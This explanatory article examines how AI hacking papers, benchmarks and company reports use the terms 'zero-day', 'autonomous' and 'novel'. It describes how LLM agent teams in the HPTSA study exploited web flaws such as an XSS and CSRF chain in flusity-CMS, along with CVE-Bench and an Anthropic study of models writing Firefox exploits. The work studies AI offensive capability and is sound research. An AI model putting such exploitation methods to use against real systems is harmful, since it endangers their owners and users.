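# Disputed meanings of "zero-day", "autonomous" and "novel" in AI hacking claims

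## What did "zero-day", "autonomous" and "novel" mean in security before the AI claims?

Since 2024, research papers and company reports about AI hacking have relied on three terms from computer security. A zero-day is, roughly, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has had a chance to fix it. An autonomous system attacks or looks for flaws without a person steering it. A novel result is one that nobody had obtained before. Many people in security object that AI researchers and companies stretch all three terms to cover flaws that were already public, operations that people directed, and results that were first only under narrow conditions. These objections depend on what the terms meant earlier, and the meaning of "zero-day" in particular was never as settled as its defenders tend to suggest.

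A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For example, if a customer of a web shop can see other people's orders by changing a number in the page's address, the vulnerability is the shop's failure to check whose order it is showing, and the exploit is the altered address. Most of the AI systems in the disputed claims are agents, which are language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) acting in a loop through tools such as a terminal or a browser.

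### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, nobody catches the mistake in testing, and the maker ships the program to thousands of companies. The program now has a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Some years later, a researcher finds it and reports it privately to the maker, who confirms it and starts fixing it. The maker, or another authorized body, reserves a CVE identifier, a label such as CVE-2026-20805 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The entry usually stays empty until the maker publishes an advisory and a patch, often on the same day. From then on, the flaw is called an n-day, or one-day. Anyone can read about it, and it mainly endangers machines whose owners have not installed the patch.

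| Stage | Finder knows? | Maker knows? | Public knows? | Attackers know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | No finder yet | No | No | No |
| Found | Yes | No | No | Only if they found it too |
| Reported, CVE identifier reserved | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they found it too |
| CVE entry, advisory and patch published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch installed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the flaw is gone from that machine |

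For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year, and that an exploit and its vulnerability last 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. Their estimate of rediscovery cannot include people who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

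Attackers can also get to a flaw first. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review of 2025 for Google (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes an extortion campaign against companies that run Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software. The attackers were exploiting the software as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle's customers could get a patch.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measures the life of a vulnerability as a series of dated events. It defines a zero-day attack as one in which real attackers use an exploit against real targets before the vulnerability becomes public. To find such attacks, Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files that exploit known vulnerabilities and searched download records from 11 million computers for the dates when those files first appeared. They found eighteen vulnerabilities that had been attacked before disclosure,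 eleven of which no one had previously recognised as zero-days. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. A flaw can therefore become much more dangerous to ordinary users once it stops being a zero-day, since they were seldom targeted while it was secret.

Bilge and Dumitras chose public disclosure as "day zero" because outsiders can rarely establish when the maker or criminals discovered a flaw. That had hardly changed fourteen years later. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined open records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date public disclosure for 98.1 percent and a patch for 15.7 percent, but the records never gave the date on which someone told the maker. Most of the exploitation dates are the days when a catalogue listed the flaw,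 which may be years after the first attack. Defining a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the maker therefore relies on a fact that the public record almost never contains.

### The competing senses of "zero-day"

The word comes from software piracy, where, according to the security writer Zeltser, "0day" seems to have meant a cracked copy of a program that circulated on or before the official release date. Security people later took the word over, and in Ablon and Bogart's account the zero became the number of days the maker has known about the vulnerability. But their preceding sentence defines zero-day vulnerabilities as those without a publicly released patch, which is a different test. For example, sixty days after the researcher's report, the maker is still working on the fix and there is no sign of an attacker. The flaw is still a zero-day under the patch definition, but not under the other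 one, because the maker has known about it for sixty days.

Other standard definitions disagree about the same flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *zero day attack* as an "attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability." That entry does not apply here because nobody has used the flaw in an attack. Bilge and Dumitras would also exclude the flaw, because they reserve "zero-day vulnerability" for one that attackers used before it became public. Charrier and colleagues would exclude it too, because they require that a flaw was "maliciously exploited in the wild before a patch was made publicly available".

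Securosis' *My Last Pitch for Defining*, a blog post from a security research firm, uses a wider definition: any vulnerability that a small group knows about and the public does not, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Once the flaw is public, the post calls it merely unpatched, partly to stop vendors from advertising "0 day protection" when they only block attacks on published flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for vulnerabilities and passes them on to the makers, also uses the wide sense in its name. Writers switch between the senses without noticing. *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) first defines zero-days as flaws that adversaries exploit before the maker knows of them or releases a patch, but its title also applies the word to flaws that researchers reported privately.

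Whether the definition requires malicious exploitation greatly affects any count. Charrier and colleagues count only zero-days that were maliciously exploited, and report 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. (Google's first figure for 2023, in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), was 97; totals can change as investigators discover past incidents.) Without that condition, the count would also include every flaw that a researcher has found and the maker has not yet fixed.

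Official glossaries do not settle what "zero-day" means. NIST calls the vulnerability "previously unknown" without specifying to whom, and warns readers of its *Glossary* not to take the entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions. In 2020 the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission wrote of an "unknown or undisclosed vulnerability", according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. In *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, an entry from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), the vulnerability may be unknown to others, undisclosed to the maker "or" without a fix, so even a publicly known vulnerability qualifies if it has no fix.

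The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people who find security flaws and the makers of the affected products handle disclosure. Its paper *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* sorts the meanings of "zero-day" by the order of six events: the maker learns of the flaw (V), a fix is ready (F), users deploy the fix (D), the public learns of the flaw (P), someone releases an exploit (X), and attacks occur (A). The symbol "≺" means "comes before". A zero-day exploit can be one released before the maker knows of the flaw (X ≺ V), before a fix is ready (X ≺ F), or before the public knows (X ≺ P). "Zero-day attack" has the same three meanings, with A in place of X. "Zero-day vulnerability" also has three meanings: neither the maker nor the public knows of the flaw, the public knows before the maker does (P ≺ V), or the public knows before a fix is ready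 (P ≺ F).

Several of these orders can apply to the same flaw. CERT/CC points out that two people may therefore agree that the flaw is a zero-day without realising that they mean different things.

A 2026 post from the security company Fortra says the meaning of "zero-day" has degraded. The term first meant an "exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability". It then came to cover any publicly disclosed vulnerability without a patch, even if nobody had an exploit, and finally any vulnerability without a patch, even an undisclosed one. The post's author accuses Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of abusing this last usage. He argues that "zero-day" used to serve as an alarm for the people who run computer systems, and that it is no longer useful as one if it applies to every unpatched flaw.

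The actual history was less tidy. In May 2006, a commenter under Microsoft's *what is a zero day* called "0-day" slang whose definition varied between subcultures, and recommended plain words such as "unpatched". In the mailing-list thread that includes Perrin's *Re: defining 0day* (2007), one participant wanted the term banished, arguing that every exploit by a third party is a zero-day "to _somebody_". The Securosis author argued against Fortra's second sense, but his wording suggests he expected to lose. Ablon and Bogart used the third sense in 2017 for a collection of exploits, more than half of which were publicly unknown, so AI companies did not invent it. Some professionals gave up on the word, including CERT/CC, which deliberately avoids it in its guide to vulnerability disclosure.

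Most practitioners would still use "zero-day" for a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know of or has had no time to fix, or for an exploit of one. They disagree about whether an exploit or attack must exist, and about whether a flaw stops being a zero-day when the maker learns of it, when the public does, or when it is patched. In the older usage, however, the people who are unaware or unprepared are always makers, defenders or the public. The attacker's knowledge is not part of the definition, except that an attacker must know of the flaw to use it.

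### One, two or three zero-days in January 2026

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and journalists and security firms then report how many of the flaws were zero-days. For January 2026, their counts ranged from one to three. Cybersecurity Help's *Microsoft’s January 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes over 100 security issues, one zero-day* (2026) and Paganini's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday security updates for January 2026 fixed actively exploited zero-day* (2026) reported one. Tenable's *Microsoft’s January 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 113 CVEs (CVE-2026-20805)* (2026) reported two. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Fixes Three Zero-Days on Busy Patch Tuesday*, CrowdStrike's *January 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) and SC World's *Microsoft January 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) reported three. SC World's total combined one "actively exploited" zero-day with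 two "publicly disclosed" ones.

Fortra traced the disagreement to Microsoft's data, which show whether attackers had exploited each flaw and whether it was already public. Five January flaws were marked as exploited or already public, but two of them came out after the Tuesday release, leaving three.

| Vulnerability | Exploited before the patch? | Public before the patch? | Who counted it as a zero-day |
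|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-20805, in the Windows Desktop Window Manager | Yes | No | All six outlets |
| CVE-2026-21265, expiring Secure Boot certificates | No | Yes | Tenable, Infosecurity Magazine, CrowdStrike, SC World |
| CVE-2023-31096, in a driver for Agere modems | No | Yes | Infosecurity Magazine, CrowdStrike, SC World |

The table contains one zero-day if the term requires an attack, and three if disclosure without a patch is enough. Tenable counted two because it left out the modem flaw, whose identifier came from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, rather than from Microsoft. That was a bookkeeping choice, not a different definition of "zero-day". The modem flaw is also the odd case in the table. It had been public for more than two years, with a credible write-up, but three outlets still called it a zero-day because Microsoft had not dealt with it. Under the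 sense in Securosis' post, it stopped being a zero-day in 2023.

Under Fortra's third and widest sense, practically all of the 112 newly patched vulnerabilities that CrowdStrike counted in the release were zero-days on the Monday, because they were still unpatched. That total differs from all of the numbers above.

### Automation and the jobs left to people

The definition of "autonomous" has no comparable history of dispute, though programs have attacked computers without human control for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 copied itself between computers by exploiting flaws in common network programs and guessing passwords. In January 2003, the Slammer worm reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that targeted industrial control systems, used four zero-day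 vulnerabilities, as Bilge and Dumitras note. An attack can therefore run by itself on old flaws or secret ones, so calling it autonomous does not indicate whether it used a zero-day.

Defenders used automation too. Vulnerability scanners compare the software on a network with a list of known flaws. Fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and have found many previously unknown flaws. The free tool sqlmap, which dates from 2006, tests a web address for SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed into a form run as a database command. If it finds one, it can then copy the contents of the database.

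The high point of autonomous hacking before language models was the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final in August 2016, seven machines found flaws in programs they had not been given before, wrote exploits against their rivals and patched their own copies without human help. The organisers had written the programs for the contest, to run on a much simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

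All these systems deserve the word "autonomous" in some sense. What differs is the share of the work that people kept, and five jobs are worth separating:

- choosing the target, which may mean a company, a program or a single function in the code;
- supplying information, from a bare web address to a full description of the flaw or a library of ready-made attacks;
- acting, that is, running the commands and reacting to what comes back;
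- approving steps, especially those that would do damage or touch somebody else's machine;
- verifying the result, and throwing out false alarms before anyone announces a number.

A worm's author writes the exploit and the rule for picking addresses in advance, and nobody approves or verifies anything after the release. A sqlmap user picks the website and reads the results, and by default the tool occasionally prompts them to choose how to proceed. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the organisers selected the programs and decided what would count as proof of an exploit. The machines carried out every action without human approval, and an automatic referee verified the results.

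Claims of autonomy usually concern who carries out the steps of an attack or a search for flaws. People may still choose targets, approve steps or check results while an AI system does the rest, and this human supervision varies in degree. For an attacker short of skilled staff, carrying out the steps may well be the part that matters, since choosing a victim takes a minute. In a search for unknown flaws, checking the results can matter more. If a program produces a thousand suspected vulnerabilities and an expert spends a month confirming ten of them, the program has automated the easier part of the work.

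### New instances, new classes, new techniques

A claim of novelty can refer to a class of vulnerability, an instance of that class, or a technique for exploiting it. SQL injection is a class, a type of mistake that programmers have made in many products. An unprotected search box in one version of one web shop is an instance. If the shop's page displays nothing from the database, one technique is to tell the database to pause if the first letter of a password is "a", and then time the response. That technique was once new, but anyone can now use it through sqlmap, which automates it.

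New instances of known kinds of flaw are routine. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy worked with a copy of the CVE catalogue that held 418,263 records, the great majority of which describe another case of a familiar mistake. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), one of the papers behind the later disputes, also distinguishes new instances from new classes. It gives the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on his behalf. This class has been known since at least 2011, but its instances still have to be found one at a time. An attacker needs only one of them, so an unoriginal flaw can be very useful.

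Even zero-day attacks rarely depend on original techniques. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviews twenty years of documented cases: 42 incidents collected for the paper and two public databases of 380 and 892 records. The novelty lay in the undisclosed vulnerability, not in how the attackers behaved, and the most common flaws were memory-handling errors, which programmers have known about for decades. This result partly reflects how the cases were selected, since both databases include only those in which attackers exploited a software vulnerability before it was public. But Charrier and colleagues report something similar for 2025, when memory errors made up roughly 35 percent of the zero-days they tracked.

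Charrier and colleagues credit commercial spyware vendors with novel ways around recent defences in mobile phones. But novelty, like "zero-day", depends on who is judging. They also describe an attack on Android that escaped the Chrome browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain a hijacked web page, by sending a malicious object to a privileged part of the system. They write that the class of flaw and the route may have been new to the public, but that they had seen attackers take the same route before with other vulnerabilities.

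### Knowledge cutoffs and memorised answers

Machine-learning researchers had changed the meaning of "zero-day" well before anyone used a language model to attack a web server. Jibunoh and colleagues examined systems that learn to detect intrusions in network traffic, and found that many of their designers treat a zero-day attack as one that looks unlike anything familiar. One detector they describe learns a boundary during training and flags whatever falls outside it; its designer tested it on simulated zero-day data. In such work, an attack counts as new if it differs from the training data. But an attack on an undisclosed flaw can produce traffic that looks ordinary, so Jibunoh and colleagues distrust the detection rates reported for these systems.

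Developers train a language model on text gathered up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. That text can include CVE entries, vendors' advisories, researchers' write-ups and published exploit code. If the model exploits a flaw in a test that was disclosed before the cutoff, it may have worked out the attack or reproduced one from its training data. The transcript of a successful attack does not always show which.

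Evaluators have a few ways around this. They can plant flaws in programs written for the test, as DARPA did, but these may be easier than real ones. They can have the model search current software and wait for the makers to confirm what it reports, but then nobody knows how many flaws it missed. Or they can use past-cutoff vulnerabilities, which are real flaws made public only after the model's knowledge cutoff. These have a known answer that the model should not have seen.

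The word "should" covers several difficulties. Information about a vulnerability becomes public in stages. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied exploited vulnerabilities and found that, when the first recorded public exploit came after disclosure, the median delay was 610 days. A model can therefore have read the description of a flaw without having seen an exploit for it. The reverse also happens, when a researcher's write-up circulates before the CVE entry exists. An agent with a web browser may look the answer up. A model that has read about a thousand SQL injections also has plenty of help with the next one, as human testers do. A reader raised the question "How unknown?" in a comment under *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2024).

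Schneier, a well-known writer on security, shared the abstract of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* and added that the models were exploiting zero-days, "which means they are not trained on them". Within two hours, a reader objected to this use of "zero-day", saying that the term means a flaw unknown to its maker and the wider public.

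## Is a vulnerability published after a model's training cutoff a zero-day?

A vulnerability published after a model's training cutoff is not a zero-day in the usual sense. Once a flaw is in the public catalogue, the software's maker and any attacker can read about it, even if it is missing from the model's training data. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the paper that Schneier shared, nevertheless calls a set of such flaws zero-days, and benchmarks and at least one company report have since used the word in a similar way. The researchers had a good reason to test on these flaws, but it is less clear that they had a good reason to call them zero-days.

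Five researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released the paper in June 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The final version, by a partly different group of seven, came out in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

### A planner, a manager and six experts

The group's previous paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), used a single agent that took a step, looked at the result and took another. Once that agent had started with one type of attack, it had trouble switching to another. Its record of past steps also grew quickly, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

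The new system, HPTSA (short for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents), divides the job. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and which kinds of flaw look promising. A team manager then chooses an expert agent for the attempt, reads what came of it, and either sends the same expert back with more detailed instructions or calls another one. The experts do the attacking. There are six of them:

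- one for SQL injection;
- one for cross-site scripting (XSS), which plants a script in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers;
- one for cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker's page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command to another site;
- one for server-side template injection, which slips code into the templates a server uses to build its pages;
- one that operates ZAP, a free web scanner;
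- one generic web hacker.

A run against flusity-CMS, a free program for managing websites, shows how the parts work together. The XSS expert went first, and on its initial try it logged in, stopped early and produced a list of ideas. On its third try, it found a gallery add-on in the administration panel and exploited a known XSS flaw there. The SQL injection expert then failed three times. After these runs, the CSRF expert received the narrower task of looking at the menus and actions in the administration panel. It created a menu by hand, checked that it existed, and wrote a page that would make an administrator's browser repeat those steps. This flaw is listed as CVE-2024-24524.

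### Fourteen published flaws

The researchers chose flaws by three rules. The CVE entry had to date from after December 2023, when the training data for their model, GPT-4 Turbo, ended. The flaw had to be in open-source web software and have a specific trigger, so that each attempt clearly succeeded or failed. The researchers also had to be able to reproduce the flaw; according to the EACL version, they included only vulnerabilities they could exploit manually. They then installed the vulnerable software in a sandbox and let the agents attack it.

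Every item in the tables therefore has a CVE number and a publication date. The dates run from 1 February to 24 May 2024 in the final version. The headline results changed between versions:

| | June 2024 | March 2025 and EACL 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 15 in the text, 14 in the tables | 14 |
| HPTSA, pass at 5 | 53% | 42% |
| HPTSA, single attempts | 33.3% | 18% |
| One agent without a description, pass at 5 | about 20% | about 21% |
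| One agent with a description, pass at 5 | about 74% | about 76% |
| ZAP and Metasploit | 0% | 0% |

Pass at 5 is the share of vulnerabilities that the system exploited at least once in five attempts. The figures marked "about" are calculated from ratios the researchers report, such as HPTSA coming "within 1.8×" of the agent given a description.

The fall from 53 to 42 percent does not mean that the agents got worse. Among the test items, flaws in Dolibarr and Zabbix replaced one in WPZest and one in Reportico. The SQL injection expert also gained sqlmap, which the researchers had left out in 2024 because its timing attacks did not fit within a ten-minute limit. The counts are also very small, since eight successes out of 15 make 53 percent and six out of 14 make just under 43. The single-attempt figure is harder to explain, since the June version gives 33.3 percent among its results but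 uses 18 percent to calculate a cost of $24.39 per successful exploit. The later versions give 18 percent throughout.

The zero scores for the scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also call for some caution, because a test that counts only completed exploits gives such tools little chance of scoring. The Illinois researchers had written in their one-day paper that these scanners "cannot autonomously exploit vulnerabilities". The single GPT-4 agent without a description is a fairer comparison, and HPTSA's pass at 5 was twice as high.

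### Unknown to whom?

The abstract describes zero-day vulnerabilities as "unknown to the agent ahead of time", but Section 2.1 of the same paper describes them as "unknown to the deployer of the computer system", meaning whoever runs the software. A flaw can be unknown to one and well known to the other. The introduction uses a third meaning, in which the "zero-day exploit setting" is a test where the agent gets no description of the vulnerability.

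Only the last of these matches how the researchers used their labels. For comparison, they ran their older agent on the same flaws, gave it a description of each one, and called it the one-day agent. The same flaw in the same copy of the software was therefore a zero-day for one agent and a one-day for the other. In the one-day paper, 11 of the 15 flaws were also newer than the model's training data, but the group called all 15 one-days because the agent's prompt described them.

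The definition in section 2.1 also does not fit the experiment if read literally, because the researchers knowingly deployed the vulnerable software themselves. It makes sense only if it refers to an imagined victim who runs the software and has not seen the CVE entry. There are plenty of such people, but they are the usual victims of n-day attacks.

The paper also defines a one-day unusually, as a vulnerability that is "disclosed but unpatched", whereas an n-day normally has a patch. If "unpatched" describes the victim's machine, the two definitions nearly agree. If it means that the maker has not released a fix, the paper's one-day is what several outlets called a zero-day in their January 2026 counts, and a public flaw with a patch would then have no name. The EACL version adds that a one-day is known to the attacker, which brings the definition closer to the experimental setup.

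### One flaw under every definition

CVE-2024-24524, the flusity flaw from the example run, shows how much depends on these choices. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists the identifier as reserved on 25 January 2024 and the entry as published on 2 February. The entry links to a GitHub write-up that the US vulnerability database tags as an exploit. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed, a lower rating than it gives flaws under active attack. Neither OSV's *CVE-2024-24524* (2024) nor OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-24524* (2024) lists a fix, but this is weak evidence that no fix exists, because a small project can fix a bug without anyone updating the databases.

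| Meaning of "zero-day" | Did CVE-2024-24524 qualify in June 2024? |
|---|---|
| The maker does not know of the flaw or has had no time to fix it (most practitioners) | Probably not, after four months in public, though the records do not show when the maker learned of it |
| The public does not know of it (Securosis) | No |
| Attackers used it before it became public (Bilge and Dumitras) | No known attack |
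| Attackers used it before a patch was available (Charrier and colleagues) | No known attack |
| There is no public patch (Ablon and Bogart's first definition, VITA) | Probably yes |
| The public learned of it before a fix was ready (one of CERT/CC's meanings) | Probably yes |
| The agent does not know of it (the paper's abstract) | Yes, for GPT-4 Turbo |
| The deployer does not know of it (the paper's section 2.1) | No for the researchers, yes for an imagined victim |
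| The agent gets no description (the paper's introduction) | Yes for HPTSA, no for the comparison agent |

The flaw may have been a zero-day in June 2024 in some established senses of the term, but those senses don't depend on GPT-4's training. If flusity's maker had never released a fix, the flaw would have been a zero-day in those senses even for a model that had memorised the write-up. Under the paper's own section 2.1, however, a flaw that is disclosed but has no patch is a one-day.

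### What the cutoff can prove

CERT/CC's notation helps here, with P for public disclosure, A for the attack and a new letter, C, for the model's knowledge cutoff. A past-cutoff vulnerability satisfies C ≺ P. A flaw that is still secret when the agent attacks it satisfies A ≺ P. Since nobody can use a model before its training data end, C ≺ A always holds. It follows that:

- if A ≺ P, then C ≺ A ≺ P, so the flaw is also past the cutoff;
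- if C ≺ P, the order can be C ≺ A ≺ P or C ≺ P ≺ A, so the flaw may be secret or public.

A model cannot have memorised a published report about a true zero-day, because no such report exists. But a flaw that the model has not memorised need not be a zero-day. CVE-2024-24524, for example, was published on 2 February 2024, after the model's training cutoff in December 2023 but before the model was tested on it. The other flaws in the test set were also published between the cutoff and the test.

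The researchers checked manually that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities with a search engine. They had to check because reports of the vulnerabilities were already online. If nobody had published the flaws, an agent would have found no report by searching.

A definition based on training data also has an odd consequence when new models come out. The researchers later ran HPTSA with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, on the same 14 flaws. They had established only that the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data. If o3's training data included the CVE entries, all 14 had stopped being zero-days in the abstract's sense, although nothing about the flaws had changed. (The newer model did slightly worse, with 36 percent against 42, which amounts to one flaw. In 30 percent of its attempts, it copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them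 to the website.)

If "zero-day" means unknown to the agent, the paper shows that GPT-4 agents exploited 42 percent of a set of zero-days. But the set probably contained no zero-days in the sense most practitioners use. The agents found and exploited six of fourteen published flaws without having read the reports, which is a real result that the researchers could have described without the term.

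### The case for the label

The researchers acknowledged that the terms vary from source to source and gave their own definition, although they then gave another one. Testing on real zero-days would have been hard. They would have needed a supply of secret flaws in real software and would have had to report them to the makers, after which the flaws would not have stayed secret for long.

A defender of the label can also argue that it should reflect what the agent knows. An agent that has not read the public CVE entry faces much the same task as an attacker looking for a secret flaw. On this view, the experiment simulates a zero-day attack, and "zero-day setting" is shorthand for the simulation.

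This is the best argument for the paper's usage, and it holds to the extent that the simulation is accurate. The agents had several kinds of help, some of which weaken the argument more than others.

The researchers adapted the prompts for each vulnerability to supply "the necessary information, such as a user account", and in the flusity run the experts logged in with their credentials. An outsider attacking a company's website would not normally have an administrator's password. But flusity-CMS is open source, so an attacker could install a copy and study its administration panel. To carry out a CSRF attack of this kind, the attacker would then only need a logged-in administrator to click on a malicious file.

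The agents also had documents from the web. The list in the EACL version contains general works such as *SQL Injection Attacks and Defense* and *Web Hacking 101*, which a human attacker could also read, although the researchers write that they searched for documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand". Without the documents, pass at 5 fell by 20 percent, and the success rate on single attempts fell by more than half. General knowledge of a class of flaw evidently helped a lot, but providing it does not make a specific secret vulnerability public.

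The choice of experts may have helped too. In their table, the researchers labeled nine of the 14 flaws as XSS, SQL injection or CSRF, and each of those classes had its own expert. The classes are common, so a designer who had never seen the test set might have chosen them anyway. Still, the result is weaker evidence about flaws that fit no familiar class.

The agents' most important advantage was that every target contained a flaw that an outsider could find and exploit. The researchers knew this because they had reproduced flaws that other people had already found. An attacker looking for a zero-day does not know whether a program has one, and may spend a month on sound code or on a flaw that cannot be exploited. The test set included no websites without a known flaw, so it did not measure how much time the agents would waste on those or how many false alarms they would raise. It also left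 out flaws with vague success conditions, for which it is hard to tell whether an attack has worked.

HPTSA's failures support the same conclusion. It never exploited the flaw in alf.io, a ticketing system, because the vulnerable address appeared nowhere on the website or in the public documentation. It also failed on an SQL injection in an administration page that had no visible input field. In both cases, the agent had to find a part of the program that the interface did not show. An attacker with the source code could have searched for it there. The agents did best on flaws they could reach by clicking through a website and trying things.

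Outsiders cannot tell how much else the prompts revealed. OpenAI asked the researchers to keep the agents confidential, and they released neither the code nor the prompts. The final version describes the prompts in general terms. The researchers told each agent that it was a white-hat hacker with the owner's permission, gave it the task of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and explained its speciality. They give only one example of information they added for a particular flaw, a user account.

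### The flaw that was not on the list

One step in the flusity run came closer to a true zero-day than any of the listed successes. On its second try, the XSS expert logged in, opened the administration panel, wrote a post containing a script and published it on the main page. The script worked. The researchers note that this exploited an XSS vulnerability, "but not the XSS vulnerability mentioned in the CVE".

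There are at least three explanations. The agent may have found a flaw that nobody had reported, which would have been a zero-day in the ordinary sense. It may have found a known flaw with a different CVE number. Or the program may have behaved as its maker intended. Some website software trusts administrators to put scripts in their own pages, and makers often refuse to treat that as a vulnerability. Finding out would have required searching the catalogue for other flusity flaws and asking the maker, and the paper mentions neither step.

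The researchers measured success only on the vulnerabilities in their list. This is a reasonable rule for a benchmark, because it stops an agent from getting credit for something else that happens to work. But it also means that the paper's percentages exclude any unreported flaws the agents may have found.

### Who objected

The clearest objection by a named researcher is in Henke's *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on an agent for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Henke refers to "so-called 'zero-day vulnerabilities'" and points out that the term is usually reserved for publicly unknown flaws, whereas these 15 were public CVEs. He also writes that the agents received an official description of each CVE, which makes the label "questionable", but he seems to have mixed up the agents. The Illinois researchers gave the description to the comparison agent and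 withheld it from HPTSA. His first point is correct and does not depend on the second.

Henke took the same precaution in his own test. He used three practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, that were released after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model he used. He said this was to guard against memorised solutions. He called his tests "black-box", meaning that the agent knew only the target's address.

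The other objections are mostly pseudonymous comments under Schneier's post. SHL, who complained first, insisted that security professionals recognise only the original meaning. Winter replied that the researchers had defined the term in their paper's abstract and that readers who disliked the definition could write their own papers. A third commenter said that a flaw remains a zero-day until there is a patch. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, reviewed older definitions, concluded that the field had no consensus, and suspected that the researchers had supplied their own definition for that reason.

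SHL was wrong that "zero-day" has a single meaning, as the word's history shows. But Winter's defence does not quite work either, because a definition in an abstract helps only people who read it carefully. Schneier did, and told his readers that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities". The trade news site IT Brew reported that GPT-4 agents could autonomously exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, and described the test set as "real zero-day vulnerabilities". It added that the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, but a reader who knew the usual meaning of the word would have thought they were secret. Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, told the site that nothing prevented an attacker from using the method on zero-days today. This may well have been true, but he was predicting how the method would work on secret flaws after testing it only on public ones.

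### From a cutoff to a prompt

*CVE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, made the "zero-day setting" a standard test condition. It takes CVEs from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), rebuilds each vulnerable application in containers, and reproduces the published exploit to confirm that the flaw works, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of human work per flaw. In the zero-day scenario, the agent has to break into the application without further information about the vulnerability, while in the one-day scenario it also gets the NVD's high-level description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves during an attack, accordingly uses the terms "zero-day prompts" and "one-day prompts".

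*CVE-Bench* departs further from the older meaning than the 2024 paper, which at least required the flaws to be newer than the model's training data. Its zero-day setting depends only on what the prompt contains. The flaws were all public when the benchmark came out in March 2025, so a model trained a year later may have both the CVE entries and the exploits in its training data and would still be tested in the zero-day setting.

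The original results also give reason to doubt that the missing description mattered much. *CyberEvolver* lists two best rates for each scenario, 8.0 and 10.0 percent without the description and 7.0 and 12.5 percent with it. The rates hardly differ between scenarios, whereas in the 2024 paper the agent did far better with a description. One possible reason is that the early agents were too weak to use the description. But these numbers are uncertain, since later auditing found faults in the benchmark's original evaluation, and *CyberEvolver* used a corrected release.

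AI companies have since begun using the term. *CyberEvolver*'s list of published scores includes one for a zero-day setting without source code, taken from the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's safety report on that model. The score measures performance on published flaws that the prompt did not describe, but a reader who sees "zero-day" next to a percentage could easily think the model had found secret flaws in that share of cases.

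CyberGym, another benchmark for AI agents, avoids this confusion by counting the previously unknown flaws an agent discovers separately from its score on known vulnerabilities. The term "zero-day" is then needed only for the discoveries.

### Anthropic's N-days

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, measures how well models can turn a security patch into an attack. It uses "zero-day" and "N-day" in their established senses, and defines zero-days as vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers. A patch helps attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

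The first test used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the source code changes, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not get the advisory. It first had to write a file that crashed the old version but not the new one. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did this for 14 of the 18. A working exploit also had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, again only on the old version. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two. The tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone, so these exploits would not by themselves take over a complete browser.

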